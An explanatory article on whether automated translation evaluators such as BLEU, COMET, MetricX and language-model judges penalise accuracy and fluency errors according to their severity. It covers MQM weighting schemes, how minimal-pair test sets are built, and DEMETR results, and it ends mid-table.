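# Do automated translation evaluators tell accuracy errors from fluency errors, and minor errors from serious ones?

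## What are accuracy errors, fluency errors and severity, and what do automated evaluators score?

Machine translation evaluation judges how well a computer has translated a text. Professional translators give the most trusted judgments, but they are expensive. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of about one US dollar to have three annotators check one segment, usually a sentence. Developers therefore rely on automated evaluators, which are programs that score translations. They use the scores to rank competing systems, to pick the best of several candidate translations, and sometimes to decide whether a text can be released before anyone has read it. A single score has to cover errors in both meaning and language, whether trivial or dangerous.

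The example is a German instruction for taking a medicine, "Nehmen Sie nach dem Abendessen höchstens zwei Tabletten mit einem Glas Wasser ein." The table gives a correct English translation and four damaged ones. Each damaged translation forms a minimal pair with the correct one, meaning that the two differ only by one inserted error.

| Version | English text |
|---|---|
| Sound | Take no more than two tablets with a glass of water after dinner. |
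| Minor accuracy error | Take no more than two tablets with a cup of water after dinner. |
| Major accuracy error | Take no fewer than two tablets with a glass of water after dinner. |
| Minor fluency error | Take no more than two tablet with a glass of water after dinner. |
| Major fluency error | Take no two more than tablets a glass with of water after dinner. |

Any sensible scorer should rank the sound version highest. It should also penalize "no fewer than" far more than "cup", since the first turns a maximum dose into a minimum and the second only changes the drinking vessel. Of the two fluency errors, the scrambled sentence is worse because it takes real effort to understand, while the missing "s" hardly slows the reader.

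It is harder to compare accuracy errors with fluency errors. The scrambled instruction looks broken, so a patient will probably ask somebody about it. The instruction with "no fewer than" is perfect English, and nothing in it warns the patient. This may be a reason to penalize the accuracy error more, but the human scoring scheme that most researchers use penalizes both equally. An experiment in *Penalizing Length* (2025) combines type and severity in the same way, which gives four kinds of error, and puts one of them in the first segment of each passage.

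### Two types of error and a blurred border

An accuracy error, which some papers call an adequacy error, occurs when the translation changes the meaning of the source, or adds or omits content. A fluency error is a fault in the language of the translation, such as bad grammar, spelling or word order. The distinction is central to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which human experts mark each error with a type and a severity, and a formula sums the weighted errors into a score.

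The draft list of error types from the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* at W3C, which develops web standards, gives a practical test for telling accuracy errors from fluency errors. A checker can assess accuracy only by comparing the translation with its source, but can assess fluency without knowing that the text is a translation. The list's example of a mistranslation is close to the tablet case. The source text forbids doses above 200 mg, but the translation leaves out the "not" and prescribes them.

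Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators mark errors in English-to-Croatian machine translations. They report that the distinction between accuracy and fluency errors seems obvious at first but is far from obvious in practice. In one of their examples, "websites provide" became the Croatian for "website provide". The singular noun is a mistranslation, and it also breaks subject-verb agreement, which is a grammar error. Correcting the noun would fix both problems. The MQM guidelines allow only one label here, and accuracy takes precedence over fluency if the source contains the information needed to decide, so the error counts as a mistranslation.

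Suppose a translation drops the subject, so that "Sie hat den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben" ("She signed the contract yesterday") becomes "Signed the contract yesterday." A reader who knows no German can see that the English sentence lacks a subject. But the translation leaves out the German "Sie", so under the precedence rule the error is an omission, which counts as an accuracy error.

Chinese and Japanese often omit pronouns, and *Autocorrect in the Process of Translation* (2021) describes how these gaps lead to grammatical errors or semantic inaccuracies in English. If the source sentence has no pronoun, the same English fragment omits no word from the source, so the case for calling it a fluency error is much stronger. If the system guesses "he" and the signatory was a woman, the sentence is flawless English but contains an accuracy error.

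Other schemes divide accuracy from fluency differently. The annotator guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) break ties between equally severe errors by the order of the list, which puts accuracy before fluency. A Korean scheme in *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) counts untranslated text as both. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the error labels from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, which runs the field's yearly comparisons of systems and evaluators) into the two types. The language pairs had different label sets, so inappropriate terms were put under fluency for English–German and wrong terms under accuracy for English–Spanish. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) puts terminology in a third category. A finding that an evaluator is weak on fluency therefore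 depends partly on which scheme the experimenter used.

People also disagree when they use the same list of error types. The two Croatian annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 for accuracy and 0.43 for fluency, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement fell to 0.56 and 0.29 on the output of the neural system, the most fluent of the three they marked. Klubička and colleagues suspect that errors in smoother text are more debatable. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) treats such disagreement as a property of language itself, which better training of annotators can reduce but not remove.

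### Severity and the MQM weights

Severity is how much an error harms the reader's understanding or use of the text. In Freitag and colleagues' version of MQM, annotators choose severity independently of error type. Professional translators marked up ten sets of human and machine translations for 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English ones. Three translators rated each segment with the whole document in view. For each error, they highlighted the faulty text (the error span) and chose a type and a severity.

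A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because the meaning changes significantly or because the error stands in a prominent place. A minor error misleads nobody, though a reader would notice it. A third level, neutral, records personal preference and costs nothing. The penalty for a segment is then

5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors),

where the middle term leaves out punctuation. A segment too garbled for annotators to pick out individual errors gets the label "non-translation" and a flat 25. Since annotators mark at most five errors per segment, 25 is also the ceiling. The final score is the average over annotators, so if two of them mark "no fewer than" as major and the third overlooks it, the segment scores (5 + 5 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3.

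The low weight for punctuation applies to errors such as the wrong style of quotation marks, which a program can fix afterwards. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, like the missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as major and gets the full weight of 5. As this example shows, the definitions leave little room for a major error of pure fluency, because an error that changes the meaning is also partly an accuracy error.

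Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by testing its effect on the ranking of systems, not by measuring harm to readers. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They dropped the further level "critical", which many MQM schemes include, because its definition depends on the application and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. That seems reasonable for the news articles they used, but for a medicine label it removes the one level that would single out the tablet error.

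An evaluator that reproduced this scheme exactly would deduct five times as many points for a major error as for a minor one. It would deduct the same amount for accuracy and fluency errors of equal severity, except for minor punctuation errors. In the tablet example, it would deduct 1 point each for "cup" and "two tablet", and 5 points each for "no fewer than" and the scrambled sentence.

Even with equal weights, accuracy errors can contribute more to the total than fluency errors. In the study, the best machine system for Chinese–English received 3.71 penalty points per segment for accuracy errors and 1.31 for fluency errors. An evaluator could therefore agree quite well with human scores overall while handling fluency badly.

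### Other weights for other uses

Translation services that are accountable for the consequences of errors use different weights. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) gives minor, major and critical errors weights of 50, 150 and 1,500. The table rescales several schemes so that a minor error has a weight of 1.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
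| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | not used |
| Earlier MQM recommendation | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| MQM default in Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Prieto Ramos (legal translation) | 1 | 3 | 5, or disqualification |

The Parliament deducts far more for critical errors than for major ones. In a sample of 1,500 characters, for an error type with a weight of 1, a minor error takes about 3 points off a mark of 100, a major error 10, and a critical error all 100. Prieto Ramos illustrates the critical level with interest of $870,941 that became $870.94 million in Spanish. The same framework makes severity depend on context, so a punctuation error can be harmless in one clause and critical in another.

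Lommel and colleagues define a critical error as one that makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or poses a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm, and note that in many quality systems a single critical error fails the translation. They also let users weight error types differently. A client with legal content may want accuracy errors penalized more heavily than style errors, and a marketing department may want the reverse. The acceptable number of penalty points also varies. In their illustration, it is 5 per thousand words for a buyer of legal translation and 28 for a forum where users give each other technical help.

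The research weights are a convention, and a hospital or a court could reasonably reject them. Under those weights, five missing plurals carry the same penalty as one mistranslation that turns a maximum dose into a minimum. An evaluator may therefore match MQM perfectly and still be unsuitable for a pharmacy.

### What each family of evaluator takes in and puts out

The errors an evaluator can detect depend first on its input. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three set-ups, in which the evaluator receives the translation along with a trusted human translation (the reference), the source, or both. An evaluator that compares the translation with a reference is called reference-based. Scoring from the source and the translation alone is called quality estimation, and it is usually the only option for a new text, because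 nobody has translated that text yet. A program given only the English could never catch "no fewer than", because the English is fine.

The **string-overlap** metrics BLEU and chrF compare the translation with the reference and don't use the source. BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score if the translation is too short. chrF counts matching character sequences instead, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less. Both metrics output a number, and both rely, as Flamich and colleagues put it, on the hope that a translation worded like the reference will also be close to it in meaning.

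The tablet example shows how loose that link is. With the correct version as the reference, and counting only words, BLEU gives "cup" 76 out of 100, "no fewer than" 79, "two tablet" 76 and the scrambled sentence 31. The dangerous error, "no fewer than", loses the fewest points only because it is near the start of the sentence, where fewer four-word sequences include it. One sentence isn't enough to judge a metric meant for whole test sets, but nothing in the formula would correct this order.

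**Embedding similarity.** BERTScore also compares the translation with a reference, but it replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context. It pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. A good synonym therefore lowers the score only slightly, whereas BLEU treats it as a mismatch. The weakness is that opposites such as "more" and "fewer" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can also be similar.

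Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks that learn from human ratings to predict the score a human would give. Their current reference-based versions use the source, the translation and a reference translation. Higher COMET scores mean better quality, while MetricX predicts a penalty from 0 to 25, as in MQM, so lower is better. Both also have quality-estimation (QE) versions that don't use a reference, such as the MetricX-24 QE model in *Penalizing Length*. Each metric outputs a single number without labelling error types or severity, and it has to learn any difference in weight between major and minor errors from its training examples.

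Flamich and colleagues object to combining accuracy and naturalness in a single score. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" loses that information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They prove that, in nearly all practical cases, a system near the limit of what is achievable can gain naturalness only by losing accuracy, and they want developers to report the two separately. The proof applies to a system's output as a whole, so many individual sentences, including the tablet instruction, can still be both accurate and natural.

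**Error-span models.** xCOMET extends the trained metric. It gives an overall score, marks the parts of the translation it predicts are wrong, and grades each as minor, major or critical. It can work with or without a reference translation. It does not label the type of error, so users can't tell from its output whether a marked error is one of accuracy or fluency.

**Language-model judges.** These are general language models that receive a written prompt instead of special training. GEMBA is a family of such prompts for GPT models. The best known, GEMBA-MQM, uses no reference translation and asks for a list of errors, each with a type and a severity. The prompt, which *M-MAD* (2024) reproduces, contains three worked examples that list each error with a label and the words at fault, such as an omission of "the account holder". *The Devil is in the Errors* introduced AutoMQM, which follows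 the same idea, and developers have since also fine-tuned models for it.

A short program then turns the list into a score. Zhan and colleagues deduct 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. This restores the critical level, which human annotators in the scheme of Freitag and colleagues could not use. A judge that labels "no fewer than" as critical may therefore be right about the danger and still differ from the human score by 20 points.

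Some developers have a second language model score the list, but Zhan and colleagues found that the resulting scores closely tracked the second model's own, so it is hard to tell which model's judgment they reflect. The fixed rule is easier to audit. It guarantees the five-to-one ratio if the labels are right, so when a score looks wrong, a user can read the list and find the error that the judge missed or misgraded. COMET and MetricX produce no such list, so researchers can learn how they weigh errors only by changing a translation and seeing how much the score changes.

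## How can a test change one error and nothing else?

Two translations from real systems rarely differ in only one error, so tests that use them are hard to interpret. Many of these translations already carry human MQM marks, so a researcher could check, without editing anything, whether an evaluator's scores follow the accuracy penalties more closely than the fluency penalties. Most meta-evaluation, the testing of evaluators themselves, similarly measures how well an evaluator's scores agree with human ones.

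### Why agreement with human scores is not enough

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, turned the MQM marks on WMT translations into separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Across all the translations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.39, so translations with few accuracy errors tended to have few fluency errors. Among translations of the same source sentence, the correlation was usually negative. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. For example, a German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" with the everyday verb "gab" ("gave") scored 23 out of 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, while one with the more exact but formal "stellte ... aus" scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

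Because of the pooled correlation, an evaluator can seem to measure accuracy when it responds only to fluency. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) trained such an evaluator on fluency penalties alone and gave it only the translation, with no source or reference. In pairs where one system had better human scores for both accuracy and fluency, the evaluator picked that system 84% of the time. These pairs made up 67% to 74% of all pairs in the five test sets.

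An evaluator that ignores fluency can do even better. The systems in these test sets differed more in accuracy than in fluency, so the overall human ranking depended mostly on accuracy. Ranking the systems by accuracy penalties alone put 96% of system pairs in the same order as the overall ranking, compared with 76% for fluency penalties alone.

An evaluator's correlation with human scores also depends on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) notes that leading evaluators reached correlations of up to 0.9 over a large set of systems, but that some correlations turned negative when only the four best systems were included. A few very bad systems can inflate the correlation because they are easy to tell apart from good ones.

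WMT organisers have used "sentinel" evaluators, which receive too little information to do the job properly, to try to expose the problem. One of them gets only the translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses the sentinels to compare meta-evaluation methods, on the reasoning that a sound method should rank them low. This helps in choosing a method, but it doesn't show how much an evaluator lowers a score for a wrong number. To measure that, a researcher has to put a wrong number into a translation.

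### Building a minimal pair

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built the most careful general test set, *DEMETR*, which has about 31,000 examples with 35 kinds of change. They took 100 sentences in each of ten languages, with human translations into English, and discarded sentences with faulty sources or references. They then ran the sentences through Google Translate and edited or replaced any output with a critical error. Each item therefore had a source, a human reference and a reasonably sound machine translation, and they introduced errors only into the machine translation.

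The reference needs to be a separate translation from the sound version. Otherwise, a reference-based evaluator would compare the sound version with itself, and any edit would lower the score. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) introduced errors into the reference translations, so it tested only evaluators that don't use a reference.

Karpinska and colleagues inserted errors in three ways:

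- **By rule.** A program can swap two neighbouring words or delete the final full stop. With a grammatical parser it can also find a pronoun and change "he" to "she".
- **By hand.** To replace "ceremonies" with the vaguer "activities", a person has to confirm that the vaguer word really is a worse translation.
- **With a language model.** GPT-3 suggested antonyms, and people chose and corrected them.

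They also kept the errors believable. A wrong month had to lie between 1 and 12, and a changed year could not turn "from 1920 to 1930" into an impossible period. When they removed a phrase, they chose the shortest one where they could, to keep the sentence close to its original length.

Newer tests leave more of the editing to language models. *Penalizing Length* prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to introduce exactly one error of a given type and severity without significantly changing the length. *XQ-MEval* (2026) restricts the model further by marking a stretch of the sentence and telling the model to damage some words of its choice within it and leave the rest unchanged.

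Models don't always follow instructions, and the instructions themselves can contain mistakes. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, give GPT-4o-mini an example of how to drop a subject. "The Master said, 'The gentleman studies virtue'" becomes "Said, 'The gentleman studies.'" The example drops the subject, "The Master", but it also drops "virtue", the object of another verb. A model that followed this example would produce pairs with two errors.

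A program can compare the two versions word by word and reject any pair with changes outside the intended place, but people have to check whether the change inside that place is exactly one error of the right kind. Quinjica and colleagues had two co-authors trained in modern and Classical Chinese vet at least 100 examples per category, and kept only pairs that clearly showed the intended change and no other. The idiom study checked ten random examples per error type. Even if all ten were right, about a quarter of the edits could still be wrong. *Penalizing Length* describes no human check of its inserted errors.

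The last step is to score both versions with the same source and, if the evaluator uses one, the same reference. The only likely mistake here is to misread the direction of the scale. Lower scores are better for MetricX, so *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) defines its sensitivity as a rise in the score. The formulas below assume that the researcher has already converted all scores so that higher is better.

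### Measuring the drop

This example uses the tablet instruction again, with an invented evaluator and scores. One damaged version has "ten tablets" instead of "two tablets", and the other repeats its last word, ending in "after dinner dinner".

| Version | Invented score | Drop | Drop ÷ drop for an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.85 | – | – |
| Wrong number | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
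| Repeated word | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Empty | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

**Detection rate.** The simplest measure counts how often the evaluator puts the two versions in the right order:

detection rate = (pairs in which the sound version scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

The invented evaluator detects both errors, so its detection rate on these two pairs is 100%. But it lowers the score by 0.02 for the overdose and by 0.15 for the harmless stutter. The detection rate doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether the score fell.

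Karpinska and colleagues give no credit for a tie. A tie does mean the evaluator missed the error, but this rule can favor trained metrics over language-model judges, because trained metrics output fine-grained decimals and almost never tie. On pairs of equally good translations in *Penalizing Length*, the trained metrics tied in at most 0.5% of cases and the language-model judges in 12% to 18%. A trained metric with no sensitivity to an error will score about 50% by chance, while a judge that misses the same error every time can tie every time and score 0%. A fair comparison should report ties separately.

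**Drop relative to an empty translation.** To compare evaluators with different scales, Karpinska and colleagues divide each drop by the drop for a translation with no content:

ratio = [score(sound) − score(damaged)] ÷ [score(sound) − score(empty)].

They average the ratio over all examples of one kind of error. Since most evaluators don't accept an empty text, they submit a single full stop instead. In the invented case, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.65, or about 0.03, for the wrong number and 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23, for the repeated word. The repeated word lowers the score more than seven times as much as the wrong number, whereas under the MQM weights it should lower it a fifth as much.

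The ratio depends on how an evaluator scores a full stop. If the invented evaluator gave it 0.60 instead of 0.20, the ratios would rise to 0.08 and 0.60, even though it scored the two errors as before. This doesn't change the order of the errors within one evaluator, but it may distort a comparison between two evaluators. Karpinska and colleagues call the ratio a rough estimate, and Quinjica and colleagues rejected such scaling as unreliable for their texts. An average can also hide the fact that a few pairs lose a lot and the rest lose nothing.

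**Standardised drops.** Quinjica and colleagues instead put the drops of each evaluator on a common scale by z-scoring. In its ordinary form, this means subtracting the evaluator's average drop and dividing by the standard deviation of its drops. They then fit a mixed-effects model:

standardised drop = effect of this change for this evaluator + effect of the segment + noise.

The same sentence appears in several pairs, and some sentences lose more points than others whatever the error. The segment term accounts for both, which makes better use of repeated sentences than a plain average does.

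Z-scoring, however, moves zero to the average drop. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the two invented errors. The average drop is 0.085 and the standard deviation is 0.065, so the repeated word gets +1 and the wrong number gets −1. The −1 means that the wrong number lowered the score by less than the average. The evaluator still scored it below the intact text every time.

Quinjica and colleagues treat significantly negative values for errors as failures, and describe some of them as cases in which the damaged version scored higher. With ordinary z-scoring, that doesn't follow, because subtracting the average makes any smaller-than-average drop negative. Their results for chrF look very much like an effect of this subtraction. The value is +2.55 for output in Chinese instead of English and negative for every other change, including harmless ones, because one enormous drop raises the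 average above all the others. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average would have kept zero as "no change". The raw direction of each change would also show whether the damaged version scored higher.

**Change per MQM point.** Shayegh and colleagues return to natural translations but hold one type of error constant. To measure sensitivity to accuracy, they look for two translations of the same source with equal fluency penalties and different accuracy penalties. They then average

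(difference in evaluator score) ÷ (difference in accuracy penalty)

over all such pairs, and do the same for fluency with accuracy held equal. The errors are real ones, which is a clear advantage over inserted errors. But the translations can differ in wording throughout, and a difference of 5 points may come from one major error or from five minor ones. The measure therefore can't show whether an evaluator responds to severity.

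They also give a normalised version, which multiplies the raw sensitivity by the typical spread of the human penalties and divides it by the typical spread of the evaluator's scores. This allows comparison between evaluators but distorts the comparison between error types. For example, the total human MQM score changes by almost exactly one point per penalty point for both types, with raw sensitivities of 0.995 for accuracy and 0.998 for fluency. After normalisation, these become 0.882 and 0.353, because fluency penalties vary less among these translations. An evaluator that copied the human scheme perfectly would therefore appear two and a half times as sensitive to accuracy errors as to fluency errors. Dividing the raw accuracy sensitivity by the raw fluency sensitivity avoids this problem because the evaluator's scale cancels out.

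None of these measures says how large the drop ought to be. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, supply a target by asking people. Fifteen annotators rated how badly each kind of change would alter a sentence, from 0 to 10. With human and evaluator scores both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the deviation is

[human score(damaged) − human score(sound)] − [evaluator score(damaged) − evaluator score(sound)].

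If people deduct 0.80 for a wrong number and the evaluator deducts 0.02, the deviation is −0.78. The deviation is the most direct comparison with human judgment, but an evaluator that uses only a narrow part of its scale could rank every error correctly and still deviate widely on all the serious ones.

### Crossing type with severity

Even a perfect minimal pair shows only how much one error lowers the score. To show that an evaluator penalises accuracy errors more *because* they are accuracy errors, a researcher has to compare them with fluency errors of the same severity. Many error lists don't allow this. In *DEMETR*, six of the 11 accuracy changes count as critical, but none of the eight fluency changes does. If an evaluator penalises accuracy errors more on average in such a set, the reason could be their type or their severity.

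The table shows how many points two more invented evaluators deduct on a 100-point scale. Evaluator A responds only to an error's severity, and evaluator B only to its type.

| | Major accuracy | Minor fluency | Minor accuracy | Major fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Evaluator B | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

A and B would look the same in a test with only major accuracy errors and minor fluency errors, since both deduct 20 and 4. They differ in the other two columns, which is why *Penalizing Length* inserts all four combinations. A researcher can then compare accuracy with fluency at each severity, and major with minor within each type. The four drops also show whether type and severity interact, for instance if an evaluator grades accuracy errors by severity but deducts the same for every fluency error.

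The major fluency error is the hardest of the four to produce. The prompt in *Penalizing Length* specifies a mistake that makes the text difficult to read but leaves the message understandable. An edit that obscures the message becomes partly an accuracy error, while one that leaves the text easy to read is only minor. Without a human check, some edits labeled as major fluency errors probably belong in another group.

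### Harmless rewordings as a control

Suppose the invented evaluator also drops by 0.02 when "after dinner" becomes "following dinner". Then the 0.02 for the wrong number is no evidence that the evaluator noticed anything wrong. It may simply react to any departure from the original wording, as string-overlap metrics do by design. What counts is the difference:

net drop = drop for the error − drop for a harmless change of similar size.

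Some of Sai and colleagues' templates make such changes, replacing words with synonyms, contracting "we are" to "we're", or writing "2 hours" as "two hours". Quinjica and colleagues use variations that scholars of Classical Chinese would accept, such as adding the Chinese characters after a name, removing a space from a romanised name, or dividing the sentences differently. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which tests evaluators on Indian languages, uses synonyms and validated paraphrases. These hardly moved COMET scores, which makes larger drops for real errors in the same test more convincing.

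A control has to change about as much text as the error it is compared with. A missing space changes one character, so an evaluator's tolerance of missing spaces is weak evidence of how it treats a dropped phrase or a reordered sentence. People also have to confirm that the control is harmless. *Penalizing Length* had two professional annotators per language pair compare 1,851 pairs of paraphrases that had passed an automatic filter, and removed the 92 pairs that the annotators did not both judge equal.

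The filter weakens this control for the MetricX family of evaluators. It discarded pairs whose scores from a reference-based version of MetricX differed by more than one point. Because that version had already scored the remaining pairs similarly, they may make the reference-free version look less sensitive to rewording than it is.

Even after this selection, evaluators did not treat the equally good versions alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, favoured the longer one in 58% to 59% of cases. MetricX-24 QE favoured the shorter one in 56% of cases for translations out of English. Such preferences can skew tests of omission, where the damaged version is always shorter. A preference for shorter texts makes an evaluator more likely to fail the test, while a preference for longer texts can let it pass without detecting the omission.

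### What can still distort the result

**Size of the edit.** In the table of tablet instructions in the previous section, the major accuracy error changes one word, "more" to "fewer". The major fluency error puts six of the 13 words in new places. If an evaluator deducts more for the scrambled sentence, the reason could be the type of error or the amount of change. This problem is common because the most dangerous accuracy errors often involve only a digit, a "not" or a decimal point. Researchers can include edit size in the statistical model or match the errors by the number of words changed, though a scrambled sentence can't be matched to a one-word edit.

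Text length can change a score even when the translation has no errors. *Penalizing Length* joined consecutive error-free segments into longer passages, and every evaluator it tested scored the longer passages lower. Going from one segment to five lowered the MetricX-24 QE score by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. A minor error should lower the score by 4 points on that scale, so the added length lowered it as much as one or two minor errors should.

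A minimal pair largely removes this effect because its two versions are nearly the same length, but the size of the score drop can still depend on the passage's length. As text was added, MetricX-24 QE scores changed less when the first segment contained a major error than when it contained a minor one. A major error may therefore change the score by a different amount in a page than in a single sentence. Karpinska and colleagues used only sentences of 15 to 25 words, so the errors in their test can be compared with each other, but they did not test longer texts.

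Artificially generated errors can differ from those that translation systems make. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) criticises the errors that language models generated for an earlier training set as unnatural and unlike those of advanced translation systems. *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) compared two ways of making faulty translations. Using a language model to fill in masked words often produced catastrophic errors. Using real translation systems produced subtler ones, and when these systems left something out, the sentence usually still read smoothly.

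An evaluator may do well on crude deletions and still miss the smooth omissions that matter in practice. Quinjica and colleagues reduced this risk by basing their error categories on real output. Three experts reviewed translations of 150 difficult passages and derived the categories from what they found. The individual test errors were still artificial.

Karpinska and colleagues assign most kinds of change a single severity. They count every wrong number as critical, whether it alters a dose or moves the founding of a consulate from 1979 to 1997. They count every wrong tense as major, including "are both found" for "were both found" in a sentence about contaminated pet food. The human penalties in Sai and colleagues have the same weakness, because each applies to a template rather than to an individual sentence.

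Mislabelled errors can make a good evaluator look bad. If a third of the "critical" errors in a test are actually minor, an evaluator that grades each one correctly will show a smaller average drop in score for the critical group, and will seem to have trouble judging severity. Having annotators grade the severity of the error in every pair solves this problem. It is expensive, but much cheaper than having them mark up whole translations, because they already know where to look.

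Even experts who know what an edit was meant to do often disagree about whether it did only that. The two specialists in the Classical Chinese study gave the same verdict on 67% of the examples they vetted, with a kappa of 0.58. Some of the variation came from categories in which they accepted nearly everything, where kappa is unstable. Keeping only the clear cases makes each pair more trustworthy, but it also removes the borderline errors, which are probably the hardest for evaluators to detect. Detection rates on the remaining pairs therefore likely overstate how well evaluators detect errors in everyday use.

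## Do scores fall further for graver errors?

In 2022, scores often did not fall further for more serious errors. Karpinska and colleagues ran 14 evaluators on *DEMETR* and found that the neural ones detected most errors, but every neural evaluator deducted more for a word written four times in a row than for a wrong number. Later tests have mostly counted how many errors evaluators detect without reporting how far scores fall, so it is harder to tell how much newer evaluators have improved.

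### How *DEMETR* grades its errors

Karpinska and colleagues assigned a severity to 31 of their 35 kinds of change. After a minor error, a reader can easily recover the intended meaning. A major error loses some detail, although the sentence may still read well. A critical error removes crucial information or adds false information that the reader cannot recognise as false.

| Severity | Kinds | Examples |
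|---|---|---|
| Minor | 13 | Missing full stop, misspelling, sentence in lower case, two neighbouring words swapped, repeated word |
| Minor to major | 2 | Wrong preposition or article, missing adjective or adverb |
| Major | 6 | Too general a word, untranslated word, missing phrase, wrong tense |
| Critical | 10 | Wrong number, wrong name, added "not", added word that changes the meaning, missing subject |

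The other four changes are extremes for comparison: a single full stop, an unrelated sentence, the same words in random order, and the human reference itself. The grades imply that a critical error should lower the score more than a minor one, but they have no weights to show how much more.

### Detection rates

Seven of the 14 evaluators, including BLEU and chrF, measure string overlap or edit distance. The other seven use neural networks. BLEURT and COMET were trained on human ratings, while PRISM measures how probable the translation is as a paraphrase of the reference. COMET-QE and PRISM-QE use the source instead of a reference. The table gives detection rates, in per cent, for eight of the 14.

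| Evaluator | Critical | Major | Minor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| chrF | 91.1 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| PRISM-QE | 96.7 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| BLEURT | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 98.9 |

BLEU missed more than one error in five, which is a poor result when one version in every pair is worse. It detected a single repeated word in 93% of pairs, but an overly general word, such as "activities" for "ceremonies", in only 70%.

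All seven string metrics detected critical errors more often than minor ones, though one did so by only 0.2 points. Severity probably has little to do with this. ROUGE-2, for instance, detected just 47% of minor errors. It normally ignores capitals and punctuation, so removing a sentence's final full stop doesn't change the score, which counts as a miss.

Four of the seven neural evaluators detected minor errors more often than critical ones. The gap was small for BERTScore, PRISM and PRISM-QE, which detected nearly everything, but more than five points for COMET-QE. COMET-QE was weak on wrong numbers and wrong pronouns, and it scored the right translation above an entirely unrelated sentence only about half the time. In 88% of pairs it gave the higher score to a sentence missing its final full stop, yet it detected a repeated word 99% of the time.

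### How far the scores fell

Karpinska and colleagues also measured the neural evaluators' sensitivity by dividing each score drop by the drop for a translation consisting only of a full stop. The ranges in this table run from the least to the most sensitive evaluator.

| Change | Severity | Drop relative to a bare full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Critical | 0.0038 to 0.07 |
| Added word that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.032 to 0.12 |
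| Last word written four times | Minor | 0.086 to 0.72 |

Every neural evaluator penalised the repeated word more than the wrong number, although the wrong number is the graver error. The highest value for the wrong number is below the lowest for the repeated word. The ranges for the added word and the repeated word overlap, and Karpinska and colleagues name BERTScore, COMET and COMET-QE as the evaluators that penalised the repetition more.

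BERTScore deducted 7.5 times as much for putting the whole sentence in lower case (a ratio of 0.33) as for a wrong number (0.044). Its ratio for a wrong pronoun was 0.067. COMET-QE's ratio was 0.41 for swapping two adjacent words, as in "imported this into country", but only 0.16 for a negation that reversed the sentence's meaning. Its developers had trained it on MQM ratings, which normally give a major error five times the weight of a minor one.

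Some of these contrasts are unfair because the minor error changes more of the text than the serious one. In the example Karpinska and colleagues give, lower-casing alters six words, while a wrong number alters one. Writing the last word four times adds three words, while the meaning-changing addition adds one ("Plants look their best" becomes "Power plants look their best"). Their milder repetition, "duty free free", also adds one word, so comparing it with that addition is fairer.

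They do not state the ratios for that comparison in their text, but their significance tests allow a similar calculation. For each error, they compared the scores of the sound and damaged versions with Welch's *t*-test. With *n* sentences in each group,

drop in standard deviations = *t* × √(2 / *n*).

This expresses the average drop as a share of the ordinary spread of scores between sentences. For COMET, it gives the following results.

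| Change | Severity | COMET's drop, in standard deviations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
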